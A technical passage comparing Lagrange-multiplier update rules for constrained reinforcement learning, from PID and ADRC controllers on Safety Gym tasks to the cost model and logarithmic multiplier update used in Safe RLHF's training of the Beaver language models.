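Negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous step, gives a positive proportional gain. But the formulas imply that K_P/K_I = −m/(1 − m), which stays below one half for any m between −1 and 0. Negative momentum therefore can't combine a small integral gain with a large proportional one, the combination that worked best on DoggoButton1.

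Sohrabi and colleagues tested νPI on supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier and limited each layer to 30% of its full density. With the basic update, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Positive and negative momentum overshot similarly. With νPI and a proportional gain of 8, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. Neither the basic update nor νPI exceeded the limit by more than a fraction of a point, so the overshoot only wasted capacity that the limit allowed.

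In a fairness experiment, the basic update and νPI both reduced the largest gap between groups from 20% to about 1.7%, although νPI did so faster. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise in the measured violations and the multipliers became unstable. Too large a gain can also damp the system so heavily that it never reaches the limit. In the density experiments, this left the network denser than permitted.

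### PI control and the augmented Lagrangian

Until 2025, the case for PI control rested on experiments and simplified equations. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) connected PI control to the augmented Lagrangian method, which has decades of theory behind it.

The augmented Lagrangian method adds the squared penalty that Platt and Barr used, (c/2)g², where g is the violation. In a policy gradient step, this penalty contributes cg times the gradient of the cost. Together with the ordinary multiplier λ, it gives the cost gradient a weight of λ + cg. A PI controller gives the cost gradient a weight of K_I I + K_P g, where I is the running total of violations. If c equals K_P and the two methods start from matching values, they produce the same weights and policies at every step.

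The squared penalty adds a curvature term to the damping, which may weaken it. The method of Stooke and colleagues has the same term, because their λ already includes the proportional term and is multiplied by the curvature of the cost. Their equation appears to lack the curvature term, and they had seen this as an advantage over the squared penalty.

The match is exact only when the constraint is an equality, such as a cost of exactly 25. For an upper limit, the two methods clip the multiplier at zero in different places, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker result for this case: under standard conditions, both methods are stable at the same solutions and converge to them from nearby starting points. With a high enough gain, these solutions include every local solution that meets the regularity conditions, some of which the basic update cannot reach.

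The oscillation near a solution also disappears above a threshold gain, which is 0.8 in the two-variable example. Raising the gain far beyond the threshold makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that some parts of the error fade much faster than others. With a gain of 4, one part fades at a rate of 4.1, while the other fades at 0.06, more slowly than with no proportional term. The policy gets within 0.01 of the limit only at time 43, compared with about 14 for a gain of 0.8. For a neural network, nobody knows the threshold in advance because it depends on the solution. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest raising c during training with schedules already used for augmented Lagrangians.

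The equivalence also requires a single policy step per multiplier update. The squared penalty's contribution changes after every policy step because the violation changes, but the PI controller's λ stays fixed until its next update. From the second step on, PI control is therefore training on the ordinary Lagrangian, and the guarantees no longer apply. Stooke and colleagues took eight policy steps per multiplier update, so the proof doesn't fully cover the experiments that made PID control popular. For such cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

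### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

Fixed gains can work on one task and fail on another, because a policy's response to the multiplier changes during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything the controller can't predict, including noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. A small running calculation called the observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller compensates for it.

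After some algebra, the observer disappears into the gains, and the result is a PID update with two changes. All three gains now depend on a single observer gain, which the program adjusts during training according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. And the controller follows a moving target, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If the cost starts at J₀ and is neither rising nor falling, the target after t updates is

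d + (J₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 65 and c = 0.1, the target is 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. A cost of 50 at update 10 therefore counts as being on the safe side, although it is twice the real limit. If training starts below the limit, the target rises instead, and the controller may penalise costs that the limit allows.

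The table gives the share of training episodes that exceeded a limit of 25, using PPO on four tasks with two simulated vehicles.

| Task | Basic update | PID | ADRC | Average cost with ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% | 34 |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% | 29 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on every task, but its average cost was still above the limit on three of them. The results also varied a lot between random seeds, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points. PID did worse than the basic update on two tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the same PID gains throughout, so part of ADRC's lead may come from PID not being tuned for each task.

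In an ablation on RacecarGoal, the full method exceeded the limit in 33% of episodes. Removing the moving target raised this to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%. Both parts help, and much of the benefit comes from the moving target. ADRC still needs some tuning. On the same task, changing one of its remaining parameters from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

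Reducing violations sometimes lowered the reward substantially. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed constraint, ADRC combined with TRPO, a relative of PPO, cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 0.9%. The average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the reward from 1,448 to 1,081. If safety takes priority only until the average cost is within the limit of 25, this is a poor tradeoff, because PID already met the limit. It looks better if the goal is to keep each episode within the limit. On Swimmer, another task, ADRC with TRPO improved both reward and safety.

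Results were mixed with two algorithms that learn from stored past experience. With one of them, DDPG, ADRC exceeded the limit in 85% of episodes on RacecarButton, compared with 76% for the basic update. The stability proof assumes a simplified model in which the multiplier directly controls how the cost accelerates, which Zhang and colleagues present as a local approximation. They ran all their experiments in simulation.

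### Replacing the all-or-nothing response

PID and ADRC both adjust the multiplier by feedback. Computing the exact best multiplier for the current policy is possible but useless in practice. For a fixed policy with an average cost of C, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with a slope of d − C, so the best λ jumps from zero to the highest allowed value as C crosses the limit d. With a limit of 25, a rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would take the penalty from zero to its maximum. The basic update avoids this jump only because it moves λ towards the extremes in small steps.

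Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the straight line with a curve that has a single lowest point. After each batch of episodes, they find this point by ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining range. There is no learning rate for the multiplier. Unless it hits zero or its cap, the result satisfies

λ = β(C + M − d),

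where β is now a constant that sets how strongly the multiplier responds, and M is another average of the episodes' costs. M gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty, so it shows what the most successful behaviour costs.

If every episode in a batch has the same cost, M equals C and the formula becomes λ = β(2C − d), so the penalty begins once the cost passes half the limit. With a limit of 25 and the default β of 0.1, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25.

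On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed constraint, Structural Dual Adaptation reduced the share of training updates over the limit from 39% with the basic method to 6.7%. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the share fell from 42% to 13%. Rewards were about the same on Ant and somewhat higher on Walker2d. The multiplier λ moved about ten times as much per update as in the basic method, so rapid changes in λ don't necessarily hurt. Structural Dual Adaptation keeps the size of each change at most proportional to the change in the measured costs, which rules out the jumps between extremes that reduced reward on DoggoButton1.

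An early penalty explains only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that always started penalising at half the limit but didn't adjust to the current average cost. It exceeded the limit in 25% of updates on Ant.

They also used HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act on first-person images. Structural Dual Adaptation was the only method tested whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and in each setting it earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. The comparison is weaker because the other methods' results came from archived runs. In one setting, the new method earned 19.5, PID earned 9.0, and PPO with no limit earned 9.7. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so some of the gain must come from something else, such as better exploration or differences between the new and archived runs.

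The convergence proof covers policies stored as tables and trained with a bonus for randomness, and it requires the multiplier to respond weakly enough to changes in the policy. Even then, training reaches the exact constrained optimum only if β has a particular value, which depends on the optimal multiplier that the method is meant to find.

A wrong β leaves a lasting error because the formula doesn't keep a running total of past violations. Suppose that all episodes have the same cost C and that one more unit of cost always earns 0.40 more reward. With β = 0.1, training settles where 0.1(2C − 25) = 0.40, so C is 14.5. This is below the limit of 25, so the policy misses reward it could have earned within the limit. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, each extra unit of cost earns 4.0 more reward, and C settles at 32.5, above the limit. An integral term would keep raising λ until the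 cost fell back to the limit.

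## Learned multipliers against the best fixed penalty in 2,480 training runs

The studies discussed so far compared different ways of learning the multiplier. In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues also compared learned multipliers with the best fixed one they could find for each limit. They used PPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite that includes versions of the Safety Gym tasks. In four navigation tasks, a simple point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, which are velocity tasks, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant have to move forward as fast as they can within a speed constraint.

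The researchers first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, logarithmically spaced from 0.1 to 10. With ten random seeds for each multiplier and task, this took 2,000 runs. They chose two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. For each limit, they found the fixed multiplier at which the smoothed cost curve from the first 2,000 runs crossed it. They then trained new policies using either that fixed multiplier, the basic multiplier update or PID, which added 480 runs. Each run lasted 35 million time steps. The results are averages over the last 5% of training, so they leave out any earlier breaches of the limits.

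### The frontier of reward against cost

Plotting average reward against average cost for the 25 fixed multipliers gives an empirical return-cost frontier (return means total reward). No policy has both a higher reward and a lower cost than a policy on the true frontier. The frontier's slope is the extra reward available per unit of additional cost, so a cost limit is restrictive where the curve is steep and makes little difference where it is flat.

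On PointCircle1, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter after that, so lowering the limit from 20 to 10 reduces reward far more than lowering it from 40 to 30. On PointButton1, the slope is about the same everywhere. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

Slopes can be compared only within a task. Spoor and colleagues describe the velocity tasks as more restrictive because their curves are generally steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to the scale of the rewards and costs.

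Without gradient balancing, a policy trained with a fixed multiplier would in theory settle where the slope equals λ. The researchers used balancing, so the penalty per unit of cost is λβ instead, where β is the balancing factor. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, one unit of cost cancels out 0.4 units of reward. If β later doubles, the penalty doubles too.

This also means the study's fixed multipliers are not quite fixed penalties, because β changes during training. With exact gradients and λ held at 2, the cost part would always be twice the size of the reward part, and the policy could never settle partway along the frontier. In practice, noise in the measured gradients probably lets it settle there. On most tasks, both reward and cost fell steadily as λ rose.

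### No method wins consistently

The table gives the results for one navigation task and one velocity task, with standard deviations.

| Task | Limit | Multiplier | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | Best fixed | 5.80 ± 2.77 | 8.49 ± 4.84 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | Basic update | 6.62 ± 3.12 | 9.06 ± 2.46 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | PID | 22.34 ± 1.64 | 27.47 ± 2.13 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | Best fixed | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
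| PointGoal1 | 25 | Basic update | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | PID | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |
| Hopper | 25 | Best fixed | 1,292 ± 604 | 6.3 ± 6.3 |
| Hopper | 25 | Basic update | 1,683 ± 38 | 24.5 ± 6.2 |
| Hopper | 25 | PID | 1,444 ± 510 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Hopper | 400 | Best fixed | 1,980 ± 623 | 429 ± 199 |
| Hopper | 400 | Basic update | 1,683 ± 141 | 358 ± 35 |
| Hopper | 400 | PID | 1,713 ± 160 | 347 ± 45 |

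On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, PID earned more than three times the reward of the basic update, but its cost was almost three times the limit. PID gained 0.85 units of reward for each extra unit of cost, so it comes out ahead if a unit of cost is weighted at less than 0.85 units of reward. If staying within the limit takes priority, PID ranks last, because it was the only one of the three methods to exceed it.

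Spoor and colleagues use the second ordering, calling a method best if it has the highest reward among those whose average cost meets the limit. By this rule, the basic update was best in 7 of the 16 settings, PID in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2. In the remaining setting, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. On Hopper, PointButton1 and PointPush1, the basic update was best at the tighter limit and PID at the looser one. On Ant, it was the other way round. The researchers conclude that no update method is consistently best and that the best one depends on the limit.

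Some of these wins are fragile because they depend on a pass-or-fail rule. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier exceeded the limit by only 0.48, well within its standard deviation. The size of the breaches is more informative. The basic update exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, by at most 11%. PID and the fixed multiplier each exceeded it in 7, and PID's worst breach was 175%.

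In theory, training with exactly the right fixed multiplier should solve the constrained problem. With the multipliers chosen, however, the cost was far below the limit on PointCircle1 (4.75 against a limit of 25) and above it on Ant (506 against a limit of 400). Spoor and colleagues attribute this to smoothing the curves from which they read the multipliers. Unlike a fixed multiplier, a learned one can recover from a poor starting value because it adjusts to the measured cost.

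Averages can also hide large differences between runs. The fixed multiplier was best on HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, with an average cost of 284 ± 428. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one of the ten runs ended with a cost above 800.

### PID with very small gains

Spoor and colleagues caution that they tested PID at only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. They say this is the most common configuration in practice, but the proportional gains that worked well for Stooke and colleagues in Safety Gym, 0.25 and 1, were thousands of times larger.

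Suppose the cost is 27.5 and the limit is 10, so the violation is 17.5. By the formulas in the study, the basic update, with its learning rate of 0.035, raises λ by 0.61 per step. PID's integral term raises it by 0.00175, and the proportional term adds another 0.00175, which is negligible next to a starting multiplier of 1. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 time steps, a run has 1,750 updates. PID would take all 1,750 to raise λ by about 3, while the basic update would take five.

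So in this study, PID was close to a basic update running 350 times slower, and it may still have been approaching the limit when training stopped. The PointGoal1 results fit this explanation. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the basic update's cost by 16.5 but PID's by only 3.4.

### Other comparisons of PID with the basic update

Larger gains don't guarantee an advantage either. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested PID with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, using TRPO on a robot arm task and two navigation tasks. Even after considerable tuning, they found no significant difference from the basic update. The table shows the costs they recorded during training.

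| Task | Multiplier | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Basic update | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Reacher | PID | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Point Goal | Basic update | 19.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Point Goal | PID | 18.2 | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Car Goal | Basic update | 16.7 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Car Goal | PID | 13.7 | 48.0 | 83.0 |

PID had the lower mean cost on all three tasks, but its 99th-percentile cost was higher on the two navigation tasks. Rewards were nearly the same, but Sootla and colleagues saw somewhat steadier training with PID.

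These tasks were a weak test, though. None of the methods with a multiplier converged on Reacher. On the navigation tasks, the researchers set the limit at about the average cost of an agent trained without a limit, so agents needed little penalty to meet it. In Point Goal, the limit was 20, and the agent trained without a limit had an average cost of 16.2 during training.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports a clearer benefit from PID. In the library's own tests on four tasks, PID markedly reduced the most extreme costs during training compared with the basic update. But the plots omit data points beyond three standard deviations, which weakens the claim about extreme costs.

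Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, trained SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. After training, PID had a lower average cost than the basic update on four tasks and a higher one on the other four. PID may also be harder to tune when a policy has several limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, in such a test, PID followed the limits fairly steadily only within a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001.

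The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Stooke and colleagues added up violations over the whole of training, where damping oscillations helps most. Spoor and colleagues looked only at the end of training, when oscillations may have already died out on their own.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

Each of these updates needs an estimate of the policy's current cost. PPO and TRPO are on-policy algorithms, which run the current policy and can add up its costs. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC save data by reusing experience from earlier policies, but the multiplier then often relies on a critic, a network that predicts future cost.

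*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains how even a small error in predicted cost can move the multiplier λ in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic predicts 23. λ should rise, but because the predicted cost is below the limit, λ falls, and training weakens the penalty on a policy that is already breaking the limit. The same error in predicted rewards often does less harm, because improving the policy only requires knowing which actions are better, while updating λ requires comparing the cost with a fixed number.

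The critic's errors also tend to underestimate cost, which is the dangerous direction. When λ is positive, training favours actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. If two actions each cost 10, and each prediction is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the lower prediction is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions about later steps, such errors can accumulate.

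Accumulating past violations in the multiplier can't correct this. The accounting identity still holds, but for the predicted violations, so their average shrinks towards zero rather than the average of the true violations. If the critic always underestimates the cost by 4 and the limit is 25, training settles at a true cost of 29.

Wu and colleagues trained SAC with the basic update on two tasks and compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies did poorly at staying within the cost limit. To correct this, they trained several critics from different starting weights and estimated the cost as the mean of their predictions plus k standard deviations, which raises the estimate where the critics disagree. They combined this with an augmented Lagrangian to damp the oscillations.

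Violations were far more common with k = 0, and on two tasks training never produced a policy that met the limit. Too large a k made the policy overcautious and reduced its reward. Performance oscillated severely without the augmented Lagrangian's squared penalty.

They also tested the method on an advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. With the conservative estimate, the violation rate in the fourth week was 17.3%, compared with 23.1% for SAC with PID, and total payments were almost four times as high.

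A similar problem occurs in on-policy training. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated the cost in both Constrained Policy Optimization and PID training. A multiplier that uses measured costs can partly compensate, because it keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit. The critic's errors then still distort the policy updates, but they don't shift the limit that the multiplier enforces.

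### What changing the limit does

With the basic update in PPO, the limit largely determined the final cost. In Spoor and colleagues' twelve settings with a limit of 10 or 25, the average final cost was within about 5 of the limit. The policies incurred most of the cost the limit allowed, whereas a strict priority on low cost would have led to the same low-cost policy at both limits. On PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 added 16.5 to the cost and 16.2 to the reward, or about one unit of reward per unit of cost. The designer sets only the limit, and the task and training algorithm determine this exchange rate.

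A looser limit can also increase harm without increasing reward. On Hopper, raising the limit from 25 to 400 increased the basic update's cost from 24.5 to 358, while the reward stayed at 1,683. The penalty shrinks when cost is below the limit, even if extra cost adds no reward. A mixture of policies would have achieved a reward of about 1,927 at the same average cost of 358, using the basic update's policies for the limit of 25 in 18% of episodes and the fixed multiplier's policies for the limit of 400 in the rest.

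With off-policy training, the average cost can end up much further from the limit. Liu and colleagues trained Hopper with TD3, another off-policy algorithm, and the basic update. The average cost was 73 at a limit of 25, 7 at a limit of 15 and 390 at a limit of 5. They think the policy repeatedly breaches the limit partly because the multiplier falls once the policy complies, and they add a second penalty whose weight can rise but never fall. With SAC, this kept the average cost at or below 14.4 on all eight tasks, so much of the permitted cost of 25 went unused.

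Because individual runs vary, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the basic update's cost was 9.06 ± 2.46. If the runs follow a normal distribution, about a third exceed 10. Keeping 95% of runs below 10 would require an average cost of about 6. At one unit of reward lost per unit of cost removed, that would sacrifice nearly half of the reward of 6.62. On a flat part of the frontier, the same margin would sacrifice almost no reward. The researchers recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat regions, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

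## Safe RLHF: a learned multiplier in a language model's preference training

In the robot tasks, the simulator detects when a robot touches a hazard, so a few lines of code can count the cost. A program can't count harm in a language model's answers so directly, so the cost has to come from human judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a second neural network to predict those judgements and used its output as the cost in primal-dual training. The Peking University team believed they were the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with the standard preference training of language models.

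### Preference training and the penalty for drift

That standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that they have already trained on text and on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network called the reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R, and its predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

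σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the policy receives the score at the last token.

The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty for each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. A token that has become less likely receives a small bonus, but the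 average penalty over the policy's own answers is never negative.

Dai and colleagues also kept training the policy to imitate ordinary example answers. This training is a third influence on the policy, besides reward and cost, and the multiplier doesn't affect its strength.

### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, a person comparing two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm and give a single verdict. Dai and colleagues asked for separate judgements. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

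*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents a later dataset with the same two rankings, explicitly describes the conflict in its instructions to annotators. If someone asks how to build a bomb, a more accurate and complete answer is more helpful but less safe.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the judgements, which limits how precisely any model trained on them can measure harm.

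### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Rankings alone can't support a limit. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the scores predict the same rankings but no longer show where safety ends. The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well. For a pair in which people judged answer w more harmful than answer l, its training loss is

−ln σ(C(w) − C(l)) − ln σ(s_w C(w)) − ln σ(s_l C(l)),

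where C is the cost and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary. By the same formula, a cost of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

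The multiplier depends on the position of this zero. If the cost model scored every answer 1 too high, it would have the same effect as making the limit stricter by 1, whereas adding 1 to every reward would change nothing. On test data, the first cost model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero. The models for the second and third rounds of training did so for 84.5% and 85.9%, perhaps because the prompts had become harder. All three ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly.

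Both parts of the loss mattered. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the safety labels, the cost has no zero point to compare the average with, so the multiplier can't adjust and the method becomes a fixed penalty.

### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as maximising the average reward while keeping C ≤ 0 for every prompt and answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe, so they instead solve the usual constrained problem, with reward and cost averaged over prompts and answers. The average cost can stay within the limit even if a few answers are harmful, because many safe answers offset them. Setting the limit below zero, such as at −3, leaves a margin and indirectly reduces how often harmful answers occur.

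A limit of this kind is usually strictly feasible. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that it isn't hard to get a very safe policy if usefulness doesn't matter, because a model can refuse anything risky. They use such a policy to bound the optimal multiplier, which is at most

(reward lost by switching to the cautious policy)/(the cautious policy's margin below the limit),

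with the drift penalty already subtracted from both rewards. Suppose the limit is −3 and a model that refuses often has an average cost of −8, which is a margin of 5. If it earns 10 less reward than the best permitted policy, the optimal multiplier is no higher than 2.

### An update that accelerates

The basic update adds ηΔ to the multiplier, where Δ is the violation, J_C − d. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm instead:

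ln(new λ) = ln λ + αλΔ,

where α is the learning rate. (Their paper uses J_C for the violation itself.) This is a gradient step that treats ln λ as the variable, and the extra λ appears because the slope of λΔ with respect to ln λ is λΔ. The multiplier can never become negative, so the formula needs no floor at zero. But the speed of the update now depends on the multiplier's current value.

For small steps, λ changes at the rate αλ²Δ. Since the rate of change of 1/λ is minus that of λ divided by λ², each update lowers 1/λ by about αΔ. Take α = 0.04 and a constant violation of 1:

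1. If λ starts at 1, then 1/λ also starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 per update. It reaches zero after 25 updates, at which point λ is infinite.
2. If λ has decayed to 0.1, then 1/λ is 10. It has to fall by 9 before λ is back at 1, which takes 225 updates.

The exact formula runs slightly behind this approximation. From a start at 1, it gives the following values.

| Updates | λ | Weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ) |
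|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 25 | 18 | 5% |
| 27 | 176 | 0.6% |
| 28 | about 200,000 | 0.0005% |

One more update would make λ too large for standard computer arithmetic. In real training, the growing penalty should reduce the cost and so stop λ from rising. But the policy may respond too slowly, because λ rises fortyfold between updates 20 and 27. Dai and colleagues also measure the violation with a moving average, which reduces noise but adds delay.

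A very large multiplier can collapse just as suddenly. If λ is 200 and the violation changes to −1, a single update multiplies λ by e^(−8), reducing it to 0.07. If the violation then returns to 1 and stays there, λ takes about 350 updates to get back to 1.

### Unlimited credit for caution

With this update, the accounting identity that links the multiplier to past violations becomes

1/λ at the start − 1/λ at the end ≈ α × (sum of the violations).

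This update has no equivalent of the basic update's floor at zero, because 1/λ can grow without bound. Suppose λ starts at 1, the learning rate α is 0.04, and the average cost stays 1 below the limit for 1,000 updates. Then 1/λ rises to 41 and λ falls to 0.024. If the cost then rises to 1 above the limit, λ takes another 1,000 updates to return to 1. The basic update would need only 25 with the same learning rate.

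Dai and colleagues write that any change in the policy's harm quickly affects the multiplier, λ. This holds when λ is around 1 or higher, but after a long period of safe behaviour it responds very slowly. The danger is greatest if the prompts become harder during training, since the penalty may be close to zero by then.

If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, an optimal multiplier of 1 becomes 10. At a violation of 1, the logarithmic rule reaches the new value in about 23 updates, compared with 225 for the basic update. If the rewards are divided by ten instead, the basic update is faster. The logarithmic rule therefore adapts quickly when the task needs a large multiplier and slowly when it needs a small one.

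The researchers used different settings in their three rounds of training. The last column is calculated from the approximation above.

| Round | Limit | Starting λ | α | Updates until λ runs away at a constant violation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |

The limit also changes between rounds, so a policy with an average cost of −1 is well below the first round's limit but starts the second round with a violation of 2. At that violation, λ would run away in 25 updates instead of 50.

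### A cap in a later script

A cap on λ would prevent the runaway. Dai and colleagues list no cap among the settings for their three rounds, but a run script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face caps λ at 5. The script also sets α to 0.1, the limit to 0 and the starting multiplier to 1. It carries a 2023–2024 copyright notice from PKU-Alignment, the group that released Safe RLHF. The code can therefore run with a cap, but the script doesn't establish whether the 2023 experiments used one.

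With the script's settings and a constant violation of 1, λ reaches the cap after nine updates. The cap also prevents a sudden collapse, since the first update at a violation of −1 lowers λ only from 5 to 3. It does not speed up slow recovery from small values, because the script sets no minimum.

At the cap, one unit of cost offsets five units of reward, however long the policy has been over the limit. If meeting the limit requires a larger multiplier, the policy stays over it permanently. The bound from Wachi and colleagues indicates how high a cap needs to be, but calculating it requires the reward of the best permitted policy, which nobody knows beforehand. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies its own algorithm to the Safe RLHF objective, also keeps the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum.

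### What a high multiplier leaves of helpfulness

Like Stooke and colleagues, Dai and colleagues divide each policy update by 1 + λ. In the robot experiments, the division didn't change which policy was best for a given λ. With a language model, it can change the best policy if the drift penalty isn't divided too.

Dai and colleagues subtract half of the drift penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. After the division, the drift penalty's total weight is

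(β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ) = β/2,

which doesn't depend on λ. The reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ).

If the whole drift penalty had been part of the reward, its weight would have been β/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, this is a hundredth of β, so little would stop the policy from drifting towards strange answers that happen to get low scores from the cost model. The split prevents this, but it also penalises drift more heavily relative to helpfulness as λ rises. In units of reward, the penalty's weight is (1 + λ)β/2. With β = 0.1, as in all three rounds, that is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 99.

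A formula given by Wachi and colleagues for the best policy under a drift penalty makes the consequences clearer. The policy's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(score/drift weight). With the weights above, the exponent is

20(R − λC)/(1 + λ).

The table shows how much one more unit of reward, or one less unit of cost, multiplies the odds of an answer.

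| λ | One more unit of reward | One less unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 66 million |
| 99 | 1.2 | 400 million |

At λ = 99, the ordering is close to a strict priority on low cost. But the choice between equally safe answers depends mostly on which one the reference model already favoured, and hardly at all on which is more helpful. If the reference model often gives short refusals, the policy will keep giving them even when a fuller answer would be just as safe. (These are the figures for a perfectly optimised policy. PPO stops well short of that, and the training on example answers also pulls the policy towards ordinary helpfulness.)

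### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a reproduction of a model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They chose it partly because it could give both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds and called the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models and then ran the reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke harmful answers, and the prompts that succeeded were added to the training set.

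Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 also gained in head-to-head comparisons, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings like those used in chess.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

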